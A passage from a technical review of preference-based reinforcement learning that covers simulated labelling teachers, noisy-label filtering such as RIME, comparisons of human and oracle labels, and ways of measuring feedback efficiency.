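$T$ is the number of steps in an episode and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. For a walker with an average return of 800, the threshold is 0.1 × 50/1,000 × 800 = 4, a tenth of the average segment's return of 40.

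With this threshold, the Equal teacher answers "equal" for reward sums of 41 and 38 but prefers the first segment for sums of 43 and 38. The Skip teacher discards a query only if both sums are below 4. In walker-walk, a walker earns about 1 for lying flat for 50 steps and about 8 for standing still for 50 steps, so the Skip teacher discards a comparison of two fallen walkers but answers if either walker is standing.

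When the average return is only 100, the threshold is 0.5. The Equal teacher therefore gives a definite label for a gap of 2 early in training but labels the same gap a tie later.

The rule fails on tasks where all rewards are penalties. If the average segment earns −2, the threshold is −0.2. Most segments fall below that, so the Skip teacher discards nearly every query, while the Equal teacher never answers "equal" because no gap can be smaller than a negative threshold. This problem does not arise in *B-Pref*'s tasks because their rewards are almost never negative.

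### How PEBBLE and PrefPPO coped

PEBBLE scored higher than PrefPPO in most of *B-Pref*'s comparisons. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers, which never favour the worse segment, but often did badly with the Mistake and Stoc teachers.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later tested PEBBLE with higher rates of reversed labels. On walker-walk, PEBBLE's mean return fell from 749 with 10% of labels reversed to 431 with 30%, even though it had 500 labels in the first case and 1,000 in the second. On button-press, its success rate fell from 93% to 22%, again with twice as many labels in the second case.

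Doubling the number of labels doesn't make up for a 30% error rate. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer that is wrong 10% of the time carries about 53% as much information as one that is always correct. At an error rate of 30%, this falls to 12%, so a method would need about eight times as many labels to get the same amount of information.

Stoc errs with exactly the probabilities that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, so a reward network trained on enough labels can average the errors out and use their frequency to learn how large the reward gap between two segments is. Mistake also reverses obvious answers, as a person might by pressing the wrong key. The standard formula does not account for these errors, so each one causes a large wrong correction to the network.

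Lee and colleagues tried label smoothing as a remedy, replacing the label (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05) so that the network does not learn to predict preferences with complete certainty. It made little difference on the walker with 500 queries. Cheng and colleagues also found little difference with 30% of labels reversed. PEBBLE's mean return was 425 with smoothing and 431 without.

Surprisingly, Lee and colleagues report that the Equal and Skip teachers outperformed the Oracle on quadruped-walk. One plausible reason is that the Oracle never answers "equal". If two segments earn 20.00 and 20.01, its label pushes their learned rewards apart as strongly as if they had earned 10 and 40. An "equal" label pulls them together, which is closer to the truth. In discussing this result, Lee and colleagues describe Skip as dropping pairs with similar behaviour, but their algorithm drops pairs in which both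 segments are poor.

Cheng and colleagues' results partly support the finding. With PEBBLE on quadruped-walk, the mean return over five runs was 620 with Oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip. The standard deviations were as high as 194, so the differences could be due to chance. With MRN, another preference-based method, Oracle did slightly better than Equal or Skip. An oracle teacher therefore does not necessarily produce the highest return.

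### The scale of β

The Stoc teacher's error rate depends on the units of the true reward. With β = 1, the teacher has a 62% chance of picking the better segment when the segments' summed rewards differ by 0.5, and a 99% chance when they differ by 5.

On the walker, a reward gap of 5 over 50 steps is 0.1 per step, or 100 points of return over a full episode. The teacher makes almost no errors when comparing gaits that far apart, but it does little better than guessing when they differ by 10 points.

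Meta-World's newer rewards go up to 10 per step instead of 1. In the earlier sweep-into example, a 25-step segment earns 185 if the arm hovers with the puck near the hole and 25 if it fumbles. With a gap of 160, the Stoc teacher has practically no chance of making an error. The same teacher is much noisier on tasks with small rewards, so a method that performs well with Stoc on sweep-into may have been trained on almost no wrong labels.

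Stoc's error rate depends on the reward's units, even when the clips are equally hard to judge. If a designer multiplies the walker's reward by ten, the task stays the same, but a gap of 0.5 between two clips becomes 5, and Stoc's chance of a correct answer rises from 62% to 99%. The other five teachers answer as before, because the adaptive thresholds grow with the reward.

Adding a constant 1 to the reward at each step raises both segments' sums equally, so it doesn't affect the Oracle, Stoc, Mistake or Myopic teachers. But it raises the average return from 800 to 1,800 and the threshold from 4 to 9, so the Equal teacher declares more ties. The Skip teacher stops skipping, because every segment now earns at least 50.

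Lee and colleagues introduced the adaptive threshold because reward scales differ between tasks, but they kept β at 1 for every task. Dividing the gap by the threshold before applying the formula would make Stoc independent of the reward's units. Researchers could also report how often Stoc's labels differed from the Oracle's in each experiment.

### RIME and reversed labels

Cheng and colleagues' method, RIME, adds a filter for suspicious labels to PEBBLE. The filter relies on neural networks' tendency to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. A label that strongly contradicts the network's prediction is therefore more likely to be wrong.

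Suppose the network's loss on every correct label is at most ρ. It then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, which leaves at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$ for the wrong answer. The loss on a wrong label is therefore at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.1, wrong labels have a loss of at least 2.35, and the two groups are easy to separate. RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it trusted in the previous update. It adds a margin to the bound and learns only from labels with a loss below the total. The margin shrinks from three standard deviations to one during training. RIME reverses any label whose loss exceeds 6.9, which means the network gave that answer a probability of less than one in a thousand.

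RIME uses its reward network to filter out labels that are probably wrong. An untrained network cannot do this, so RIME first trains it to predict the exploration reward during PEBBLE's exploration phase. On the button-press task with 30% of labels reversed, the success rate was 22% with neither the filter nor this pretraining, 26% with the pretraining alone, 65% with the filter alone and 80% with both.

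Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with the Mistake teacher at five error rates up to 30%, with ten runs each. The table gives means over all five rates, as returns for the first three tasks and success rates in per cent for the others.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 692 | 211 | 838 |
| Cheetah-run | 605 | 341 | 602 |
| Quadruped-walk | 209 | 126 | 416 |
| Button-press | 50 | 43 | 86 |
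| Sweep-into | 19 | 16 | 52 |
| Hammer | 26 | 11 | 42 |

RIME did much better than PEBBLE on every task except cheetah-run. PEBBLE beat SURF, RUNE and MRN on all six tasks, although these three methods were designed to learn more from each label. SURF, for example, uses its reward network's confident predictions as additional labels, which may multiply the teacher's errors.

The feedback budget increased with the error rate, which the averages do not show. At error rates of 20% and above, all methods received at least twice as many labels, and on hammer they received four times as many at 30%. With the budget fixed at 500 labels, RIME's return on walker-walk fell from 909 at an error rate of 10% to 493 at 30%. With 10,000 labels on button-press, its success rate fell from 99.9% to 39%.

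### Errors on close calls

The Mistake teacher is equally likely to err whether it compares a sprint with a fall or two nearly identical strides. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) found that people's labels matched the true reward less often as the difference in return shrank, so they designed a teacher that errs only on close comparisons. It compares the returns of the two episodes from which the segments come and answers at random if they differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average return.

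Mu and colleagues call this fraction the error rate, but it isn't the share of wrong labels. With a fraction of 0.1 and an average return of 800, the teacher guesses whenever the returns are less than 80 apart, and half of its guesses are right. Late in training, when every episode might earn between 780 and 820, it guesses on every query. Because it compares whole episodes instead of the clips, it guesses even if one clip shows the walker getting up and the other shows it walking.

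A method can also affect how often this teacher errs. Mu and colleagues argue that choosing the pairs on which reward networks disagree most, as PEBBLE does, tends to pick segments with similar rewards. Their method, S-EPOA, favours pairs from visibly different behaviours, and it beat PEBBLE, SURF, RUNE and RIME on most tasks. The test suits S-EPOA well because the teacher errs on the queries that the method is designed to avoid.

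### Errors that depend on features of the behaviour

Li and colleagues compare uniform errors with eight kinds that depend on the clips. They tested RIME on three Control Suite and three Meta-World tasks, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong and five runs per setting. The main kinds are:

- Similarity errors fall on pairs whose states and actions are close together.
- Magnitude errors fall on pairs that differ greatly in one feature, such as the size of the joint torques, which can make a movement look unstable.
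- Margin errors fall on pairs for which the reward network currently predicts nearly equal sums.
- Hybrid errors combine the margin rule with one of the other two.

The table gives RIME's mean return with 30% of labels wrong. The hybrid row combines similarity and margin.

| Kind of error | Walker-walk | Cheetah-run | Button-press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 363 | 473 | 2,782 |
| Similarity | 517 | 381 | 1,306 |
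| Magnitude | 625 | 440 | 3,477 |
| Margin | 498 | 182 | 865 |
| Hybrid | 369 | 295 | 1,124 |

Margin errors did far more harm than uniform errors on cheetah-run and button-press, by more than four standard errors on both. On walker-walk, none of the four kinds did more harm than uniform errors. Across the Control Suite tasks, clip-dependent errors gave a lower mean return than uniform errors in 18 of 24 comparisons at a 30% error rate, but in only 11 of 24 at 20%.

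RIME's bound suggests why margin errors are hard to filter. If the network gives both answers a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69 whichever label the teacher gives. Setting ρ to 0.69 puts the bound for wrong labels at 0.69 as well, so the filter cannot use the loss to separate wrong labels from correct ones.

Using a filter can lower the return. On cheetah-run with 40% uniform errors, RIME had a mean return of 309 and PEBBLE 234. With 40% margin errors, RIME's mean return was 2 and PEBBLE's was 188. A ranking of methods based only on the Mistake teacher could therefore be wrong for a teacher that makes other kinds of errors.

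However, margin errors are more severe than a person's confusion, because this teacher picks the worse segment every time, whereas a person who cannot tell two segments apart guesses and is right half the time. The teacher also selects pairs by the reward network's uncertainty, which no human labeller can see. Early in training, the network may be unsure about pairs that a person would find easy.

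The hybrid of magnitude and margin errors has another weakness. Li and colleagues tried several weights for combining the two rules and, for each task and error rate, chose the one they call optimal. "Optimal" apparently means most harmful, so this selection makes the hybrid errors look worse.

Errors concentrated in similar clips can do less harm than the same share of errors spread uniformly. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model gave wrong labels 45.8% of the time, mostly for images with similar pole angles. The agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 for an agent trained with the same share of uniform errors. For two larger models that made fewer errors, uniform errors did less harm than the models' own, but those results come from single runs.

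Li and colleagues also tried ignoring the pairs most likely to have wrong labels. On walker-walk with similarity errors, this consistently beat plain RIME when they knew the true share of wrong labels. A real user would rarely know that share or which kind of error to expect.

### Human errors that remain unmodelled

Lee and colleagues tested simulated teachers with one flaw at a time, although their program can combine flaws. In a single session, a person may make accidental mistakes, judge a clip by its ending and guess when two clips seem about equally good. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that *B-Pref*'s error models may differ from real human errors.

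All of these teachers also judge by a single true reward. If two people share the labelling and one cares about speed while the other cares about posture, their pooled labels will conflict even if each person is consistent. Reversing labels at random doesn't reproduce this pattern, because the two people disagree only on pairs where the faster behaviour has the worse posture.

The simulated teachers do not model fatigue, improvement with practice, or standards that change after seeing better behaviour. The Equal teacher's threshold changes during training, but only because the agent's return changes. The teachers also have no bias towards the clip on the left. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that swapping the two clips does not change the chance of an error.

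Programmed teachers get exact rewards from the simulator, while a person watches a video from one angle. In the robot-arm soccer task, the goal frame can hide the ball. One of the vision-language models missed a ball that was already in the goal, a mistake that a programmed teacher cannot make because it calculates its answers from the ball's coordinates.

Consistent misunderstandings may be the most serious omission. Suppose a labeller believes that faster leg movement always means faster running, and so prefers a cheetah that kicks wildly on the spot to one that moves forward with long strides. More labels from this person would reinforce the error, and a filter like RIME's would have no basis for rejecting them, because they are consistent with one another.

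## Labels from real people

Researchers who test methods with simulated teachers hope that the results will also hold for people. The reasoning behind this hope is roughly as follows:

1. People compare clips by something close to the task's true reward.
2. When people make errors, the errors resemble those of a simulated teacher.
3. If one method beats another with simulated labels, it will therefore also beat it with human labels.

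In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2025) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024, excluding work on language models. They list only 22 that tested their methods with people other than the authors. Of the studies with human participants, 41% included non-experts.

### Human labels against oracle labels in 2017

Christiano and colleagues trained one agent per robot task on 700 human labels, and other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 oracle labels. People gave 5,500 labels for each Atari game.

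| Task | Human labels compared with oracle labels |
|---|---|
| Ant | clearly better |
| Other robot tasks | between half as efficient and equally efficient |
| Enduro | better, and better than training on the true reward |
| Qbert | the agent never got past the first level |
| Most other Atari games | similar or slightly worse |

"Half as efficient" means that an agent trained with 700 human labels performed about as well as one trained with 350 oracle labels. On many of the Atari games, 5,500 human labels produced about the same performance as 3,300 oracle labels.

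Christiano and colleagues instructed people judging Ant to look first for a robot standing upright and to compare speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also includes a bonus for staying upright, but they found it less useful for learning. Because people followed these instructions instead of judging by the true reward, their agent earned more of that reward. The instructions contributed as much to this success as the people did, and putting speed first might have led to a different result.

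In Enduro, an agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the game's score. Human labellers tended to favour any progress towards overtaking. In Qbert, human labels failed, possibly because short clips of the game can be confusing.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the oracle results average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. One of the researchers supplied the labels for Reacher and the cheetah. On Hopper, a contractor didn't follow the labelling schedule, which made the agent's progress irregular. Contractors also worked at an uneven pace, so their labels could bunch up on a few kinds of behaviour, a problem simulated teachers avoid because they answer on schedule.

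### Fifty people per pair

Metcalf and colleagues made a much larger comparison on the walker's standing, walking and running tasks. They trained agents on the true reward, on oracle labels and on labels from a crowd. Labelling took place in ten rounds, 20,000 training steps apart. The crowd compared 200 pairs in each round, and each run used a random 100 of them, so every agent learned from 1,000 labelled pairs.

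Fifty people judged each pair. They could choose either clip, "equal" or "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. The researchers discarded pairs for which the most common answer was "cannot tell", at most 27 per round. In total, 2,033 people in 46 countries gave about 280,000 answers.

The table gives the normalised returns, averaged over ten runs.

| Period | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
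|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one round of labels | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| While labels were arriving | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Oracle | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last label | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Whole of training | Human | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| | Oracle | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Agents trained on crowd labels were ahead of those trained on oracle labels after one round, level with them over the labelling period as a whole, and behind them after the last label. The ten runs drew on the same pool of crowd labels, so they don't show how much the results would vary with a new crowd.

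The first round allows the cleanest comparison because the agents had not yet received any information about the tasks and everyone judged the same 200 pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think the crowd took an early lead because it often answered "equal", which the oracle never did. But the lead may mean little, because the reference agent had barely trained by then.

In that round, the crowd's label matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. A crowd tie always counts as a mismatch, so the mismatch rates overstate how often people preferred the worse clip. The researchers conclude from the running task that two sets of labels can disagree often and still produce similar agents. The task is weak evidence for this, because no agent could run after one round, whichever labels were used.

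They explain the oracle's later lead by saying that people struggle to compare clips once both are close to the target behaviour. The walking task fits this explanation, since the crowd's labels matched the oracle's less often in the last two rounds. The standing task doesn't fit it so well. Metcalf and colleagues measured agreement between labellers with Fleiss' kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

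Here $P_o$ is the share of cases in which two labellers gave the same answer for the same pair, and $P_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Across the three tasks, kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If chance agreement were 40%, observed agreement would have risen from 46% to 67%.

By the eighth round, labellers agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs, more than on the other two tasks. Yet over all of training, the crowd matched the oracle least on standing. Labellers who were guessing would have disagreed with one another, so they more likely shared an idea of good standing that differed from the programmed one, perhaps caring less about the exact height of the torso. None of *B-Pref*'s simulated teachers makes this kind of error.

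Using fifty people per pair also removes most accidental errors. If each person independently picked the worse clip 30% of the time, the majority would pick it on fewer than 1% of pairs. The experiment therefore mainly reveals errors that people share, whereas a single user's labels would also contain accidental errors.

Agreement between labellers was a poor criterion for selecting training data. Training only on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, instead of 100 random pairs, lowered the normalised return from 0.87 to 0.56 on walking and from 0.66 to 0.55 on standing, but raised it from 1.01 to 1.08 on running. The drops may have occurred because people agree most on obvious pairs, from which a reward network learns little. Training on the pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

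The agent that the crowd trained to walk actually ran, so the 0.80 in the table does not measure how well people can teach walking.

Metcalf and colleagues say their results justify using synthetic labellers to develop methods and test their components. But all their agents learned with one method, a version of PEBBLE whose reward network also learns how the simulated body moves. Human labels might lower every method's return by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged, or they might lower one method's return far more than another's. To find out, researchers would need to train at least two methods on both human and synthetic labels.

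### Judging a clip as a whole

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people add up the rewards of the individual steps. Gao and colleagues argue that people instead judge a clip by how it turns out. Someone may approve of a hopper's leap if it lands well, but would disapprove of the same leap if it ended in a fall.

Gao and colleagues give the example of a choice between a risky action and a safe one. The risky action leads to a good outcome 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The safe action always leads to a neutral outcome and is better on average. In three of the four labelled pairs, the preferred clip shows the risky action leading to the good outcome, so a reward network fitted to these labels assigns the risky action a higher reward than the safe one. Their method makes the reward for a step depend on what follows it in the clip, then averages that reward over the futures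 that are likely given the recordings, where most risky actions end badly.

However, the labels in this example come from the true reward, so an oracle teacher's labels would mislead the network in the same way. The error comes from the choice of pairs, in which three of the five gambles pay off instead of one in ten. The example shows a weakness of the standard formula, but it doesn't show that people differ from simulated teachers.

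Kim and colleagues had made a similar claim about people in 2023, and designed a reward network called Preference Transformer to deal with it. The network replaces the plain sum in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted one:

$$\sum_t w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on everything in the segment up to step $t$, and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole segment, so a fall can count for more than the forty good steps before it. If people judge segments as wholes and oracle teachers don't, this network should have a larger advantage with human labels than with simulated ones.

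### Two reusable collections of human labels

Kim and colleagues collected 100 or 500 human labels for each of several Gym datasets, and other groups have reused them to test offline methods. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes these labels as small batches of expert feedback and notes that they often differed from synthetic labels.

*Uni-RLHF* is a much larger collection of comparisons by non-experts, with 2,000 for each of 29 tasks, or 58,000 in all. The tasks include Gym robots, a four-legged robot in a maze, a robot hand, driving and Atari games. The clips of the Gym robots last 200 steps, or four seconds.

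About 100 paid workers with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics supplied the labels. For each task, they received written rules and five examples that the researchers had labelled and explained. For the Atari games, the researchers also asked them to play for at least ten minutes. To check the labels, Yuan and colleagues mixed in some pairs that experts had already labelled and discarded work that fell below an accuracy threshold. With the examples and this check, agreement with the experts reached 98% on a driving task.

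These controls remove careless work, but they also make the labels less like those an ordinary user would give. A worker who sincerely disagreed with the researchers about good walking could have failed the check. The rules also settle many questions people might disagree on. Under the rules for Atari games such as Breakout and Enduro, the clip with the higher score is better, which is the same criterion a simulated teacher uses.

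The rules for Walker2d are further from the true reward. Under these rules, walking on one leg is abnormal, and workers should prefer a robot that walks normally even if it covers less ground. The rules also mention energy use, which workers can hardly see in a video. The evaluation still uses Gym's reward, so an agent earns no extra reward for learning the two-legged gait that the workers preferred.

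On the driving tasks, human labels did better than scripted labels, which come from a simulated teacher. The average success rate was 0.71 with crowd labels, 0.63 with scripted labels and 0.70 with the true reward. Most of the difference comes from a left turn at a junction, where the rates were 0.70, 0.52 and 0.53, respectively. The true reward has eight components, and Yuan and colleagues adjusted it many times. The workers' rules put reaching the end point and avoiding collisions first, which is closer to what the success rate measures.

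Yuan and colleagues also report that crowd labels beat scripted ones in all five Atari games they tried. On Boxing, Enduro and Pong, the differences are smaller than one standard deviation across only three runs. The difference is large on Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with scripted ones, though they scored 79.9 with the true reward. On Qbert, where human labels had failed in 2017, they scored 11,302 with crowd labels and 8,171 with scripted ones. The agents in the newer experiment learned from recordings of a partly trained player, so they did not have to discover how to play from scratch.

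### Whether rankings carry over

*Uni-RLHF* also lets us check rankings directly, because Yuan and colleagues trained several methods on both kinds of label. They combined three offline algorithms (IQL, CQL and TD3BC) with two reward networks, a standard one and a transformer modelled on Kim and colleagues' design. The table gives average scores over nine Gym datasets, on D4RL's scale.

| Algorithm | Reward network | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
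|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | standard | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL | transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| CQL | standard | 50.9 | 50.1 |
| CQL | transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| TD3BC | standard | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| TD3BC | transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |

TD3BC with the standard network ranks first of the six combinations with scripted labels but fifth with crowd labels. Its score drops by 23 points, which is more than three standard errors based on the reported spread between runs. A researcher who used scripted labels to choose a method would have picked this combination. The order of the other five hardly changes.

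Bad labels alone cannot explain the drop. On one of the Walker2d datasets, TD3BC with the standard network scored 86.0 with scripted labels and 26.3 with crowd labels. IQL, with the same type of network, scored 78.4 with crowd labels. The crowd labels evidently contained enough information to learn from, but TD3BC could not use the resulting reward.

The results give mixed support to the idea that people judge clips as wholes. With CQL and TD3BC, the transformer does better relative to the standard network when the labels come from people, as expected if the idea is right. With IQL, it scores about four points lower than the standard network whether or not the labels come from people.

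Muslimani and Taylor compared two online methods in a study with 16 participants. Their own method, SDP, starts from the observation that random behaviour is nearly always bad. It collects 50,000 steps of random actions, labels each with the lowest possible reward, and trains the reward network on them before anyone answers a query. The agent then practises briefly so that the first clips don't just show the same random movements. With simulated teachers, adding SDP to four existing methods on nine tasks significantly improved performance in 23 of 36 comparisons and never significantly reduced it.

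In the user study, people trained agents to swing up and balance either a pendulum or a pole on a moving cart. Seven people worked on the pendulum and twelve on the cart, including three who did both. Each trained one agent with SDP and one with PEBBLE, using 40 queries for the pendulum or 48 for the cart. They first read instructions, watched examples of good and bad behaviour and did a practice round. Sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

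SDP significantly outperformed PEBBLE on both tasks, in final return or in area under the learning curve. On the cart task, SDP also did about as well with people as with a simulated teacher. The ranking from simulated teachers therefore held with people, but this was an easy case. Random movement deserves a low reward whoever is judging, so SDP's advantage hardly depends on how people make errors. A harder test would compare methods such as RIME and S-EPOA, which were designed for particular kinds of labelling error.

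The participants were also not typical users, since 12 of the 16 had a background in AI or machine learning. Muslimani and Taylor found no significant differences between demographic groups and suggest that SDP suits non-experts, but the groups were too small to support this. On the pendulum, SDP's final return averaged 642 for participants with a computer science background and 328 for the others, but with only seven people this difference is not significant (p = 0.23).

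### Scoring a behaviour with no true reward

A benchmark cannot compute a return for a backflip, so Christiano and colleagues judged their agent's backflips by eye. Yuan and colleagues did much the same when they taught a walker to do repeated front flips. Their program sampled 20 pairs of clips every 10,000 steps and updated the reward network after every 50 new labels, up to a total of 200 labels. Yuan and colleagues report that the walker mastered the flips and show two examples, but they don't say how often it failed.

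An evaluator could measure such results numerically. For a flip, they could write a rule that counts an attempt as successful if the torso turns through a full circle and the robot lands on its feet, then report the success rate. This rule is easier to write than a reward because it only has to recognise a finished flip, not guide an agent towards one. But it would miss differences in style, and no simple rule exists for a quality such as moving like a human.

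Yuan and colleagues used human judges to evaluate "humanness", one of five attributes on which workers had compared clips of a walker. The others were speed, stride, torso height and preference for one leg. The researchers trained an agent that could aim for a requested level of each attribute, and recorded it with humanness set to 0.1, 0.6 and 1. Five people who didn't know the settings then picked the most and the least human-like of the three recordings. All five identified the highest setting, and four identified the lowest. If they had guessed at random, the chance of all five identifying the highest setting would have been 1 in 243. But there was only one recording per setting, so the test provides little evidence of how reliably the agent follows the request.

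Blind judges can also compare two methods. Suppose they watch 20 pairs of backflip videos, with one video from each method, and prefer the new method's flip in 14. If the methods were equally good, the new one would still win at least 14 pairs about 6% of the time, so 20 pairs are barely enough to detect even a clear advantage. The videos should come from several training runs.

The meaning of the score depends on who judges the agent. If the person who gave the labels grades it, the score shows whether the agent learned that person's idea of a backflip. Judges who have seen only the written goal can also reveal whether the labeller's idea was odd.

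## Measuring the efficiency of feedback

Preference-based methods need people's time to learn a reward function, and researchers compare new methods largely by how little of that time they need. Papers call this feedback efficiency, but they measure it in at least four ways. In the definitions below, $J(B)$ is the true return or success rate of an agent trained with a feedback budget of $B$ queries.

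- Performance at a fixed budget is $J(B)$ for one chosen $B$.
- The budget needed to reach a target score $\tau$ is the smallest budget that achieves it, $\min\{B : J(B) \ge \tau\}$.
- The area under the learning curve is $\sum_t J_t$, the sum of an agent's scores at regular points during one training run.
- The number of pairs per label is the number of labelled pairs the reward network trains on, divided by the number of labels the teacher gave.

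In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues compare normalised returns at fixed budgets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 queries on the walking tasks, and 10,000 and 20,000 on the robot-arm tasks. Each additional budget requires new training runs, so published curves of score against budget usually have only a few points.

### Fixed budgets and targets

*PEBBLE* tests its method with 400, 700 or 1,400 queries on cheetah-run, walker-walk and quadruped-walk, and Preference PPO, a baseline without pre-training, with 1,400 or 2,100. PEBBLE matched the return of its reference agent with 1,400 queries, but Preference PPO did not match that of its own reference agent even with 2,100.

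PEBBLE therefore needed at most two thirds as many queries. The true fraction could be much smaller, since nobody tested how many queries Preference PPO would have needed. The experiment also doesn't show which part of PEBBLE reduced the number of queries, because the two methods differ in pre-training, in the algorithm that trains the policy and in the rule for choosing queries.

The number of labels needed to reach a target score is an unreliable measure when extra labels improve the score only slowly. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung et al., 2024) tested several offline methods on eight Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher. A standard reward network trained on independently chosen pairs had an average success rate of 40.4% with 500 labels and 43.8% with 1,000. With so small a gain, a method that scores three points higher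 by luck appears to need nearly 500 fewer labels.

More labels can appear to reduce performance. On the sweep task, the standard network's success rate rose from 80% with 500 labels to 91% with 1,000, while the rate for a method that chooses queries by disagreement between reward networks fell from 94% to 86%. The ranking of the two methods therefore reversed, and the disagreement method reached a 90% target with 500 labels but missed it with 1,000. The standard deviations over six runs were between 5 and 13 points, so chance could explain the reversal.

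On three of the tasks, the standard network stayed below 50% at every budget tested, even with 2,000 labels. A claim that a new method needs "ten times fewer labels" to reach a target is meaningless if the old method never reached it.

### The area under the learning curve

The area under the learning curve usually sums over environment steps, so it depends on both how efficiently the agent uses labels and the speed of reinforcement learning. If two agents use the same 1,000 labels and end with the same return, the one that improves sooner has the larger area, though this doesn't matter to someone who only needs the finished agent. The faster one may have improved sooner because it received most of its labels at the start.

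In Kharyal and colleagues' experiments with R4, which learns from ratings, area and final return sometimes rank methods differently. On quadruped-run, R4 had a larger area than the older rating method, RbRL (70,809 against 64,727), but a lower final return (451 against 467). Neither difference was statistically significant. On walker-walk, R4 outperformed the preference-based method QPA on both measures, by 17% in final return but only 9% in area.

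The area depends on how often the researchers record a score. R4's area on walker-walk was 59,428 over 1,000 episodes. Its final return was 737, and adding up the return of every episode would have given several hundred thousand, so Kharyal and colleagues probably recorded about one value for every ten episodes. A group that recorded twice as many values could get an area twice as large for the same agent. Dividing the area by the number of recorded values gives an average return, which is comparable between papers if the training lengths match.

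A plot with labels on the horizontal axis would come closer to measuring feedback efficiency. Its area, divided by the largest budget, gives the average score over all budgets up to that maximum:

$$\frac{1}{B_{\max}}\int_0^{B_{\max}} J(B)\,dB$$

Each point would have to come from agents trained to the end with the label budget it represents. Scores from partway through a single run can't be used, because the agent has had less training at 500 labels than at 1,000.

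### More pairs from the same labels

If a teacher prefers clip A to clip B and clip B to clip C, a program can infer that the teacher would prefer A to C. The reward network can then train on three pairs from two labels. SeqRank, a method from 2023, uses this inference by pairing new clips with ones it has already collected. The SeqRank paper defines feedback efficiency as the number of pairs per label.

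Choi and colleagues extend the idea with LiRE, which places segments in a ranked list by binary insertion. The teacher first compares a new segment with one in the middle of the list. If the new one is better, the teacher next compares it with the middle of the upper half, and so on until only one place is left. If the teacher answers "equal" at any point, the new segment joins the other segment's group and the search stops.

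Without ties, inserting the $k$-th segment takes at most $\lceil \log_2 k \rceil$ labels, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ranking $M$ segments therefore takes at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^{M} \lceil \log_2 k \rceil = M\lceil \log_2 M \rceil - 2^{\lceil \log_2 M \rceil} + 1$$

labels. For 100 segments this is 700 − 128 + 1 = 573. The finished list contains 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, or 8.6 per label.

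| Segments in the list | Labels, at most | Pairs | Pairs per label | Segments that independent pairs would use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 45 | 1.8 | 50 |
| 100 | 573 | 4,950 | 8.6 | 1,146 |
| 1,000 | 8,977 | 499,500 | 55.6 | 17,954 |

The last column shows the drawback of the ranked list, which covers fewer segments for the same number of labels. With 573 labels, a teacher who judges independent pairs sees up to 1,146 different segments, while the ranked list contains only 100. Choi and colleagues call the number of segments per label the sample diversity, which is 2 for independent pairs and 0.17 for this list.

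### Why more pairs need not give a better policy

The 4,950 pairs contain no information beyond the 573 answers, because any reward function that agrees with all 573 also ranks the remaining 4,377 pairs correctly. Training on those extra pairs only changes how much weight each part of the ranking gets in the loss. A list of 100 segments has 100! possible orders, so identifying the right one takes at least $\log_2 100!$, or about 525, yes-or-no answers.

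That change of weight can still help a network learn, because training rarely fits every answer perfectly. But the 100 segments may not include the behaviour that matters, such as the puck dropping into the hole, and extra pairs drawn from them cannot add it. A thousand varied segments are more likely to include it.

In a ranked list, one wrong answer can also produce many wrong training pairs, whereas with independent pairs it produces only one. Suppose the best of 100 segments is added to the list last, and the teacher wrongly prefers the middle segment to it. Even if the teacher answers correctly from then on, the best segment ends up just below the middle, and the network trains on 50 wrong pairs.

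Choi and colleagues' results show that ranked lists can help a great deal, but the gain isn't proportional to the number of pairs. They limit each list to 100 labels by default, so a budget of 500 labels gives five lists. In their experiments, LiRE produced 11.3 pairs per label and SeqRank produced 2.2. LiRE's lists held about 47 segments each, in roughly nine groups. Without ties, 100 labels would have placed only about 26 segments, so the teacher's "equal" answers made the lists considerably longer.

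LiRE also changes the formula that turns rewards into predicted preferences. Instead of exponentials it uses the sums themselves:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\hat R_1}{\hat R_1 + \hat R_2}$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the segments' summed learned rewards, which the network keeps positive. For sums of 31 and 29, this linear formula predicts a preference of 0.52 for the first segment, against 0.88 with the usual one. To predict a strong preference, the network has to make one sum several times the other, which spreads out the rewards of good segments. The table gives success rates in per cent with 500 labels, averaged over the eight tasks.

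| | Exponential formula | Linear formula |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | 40.4 | 53.7 |
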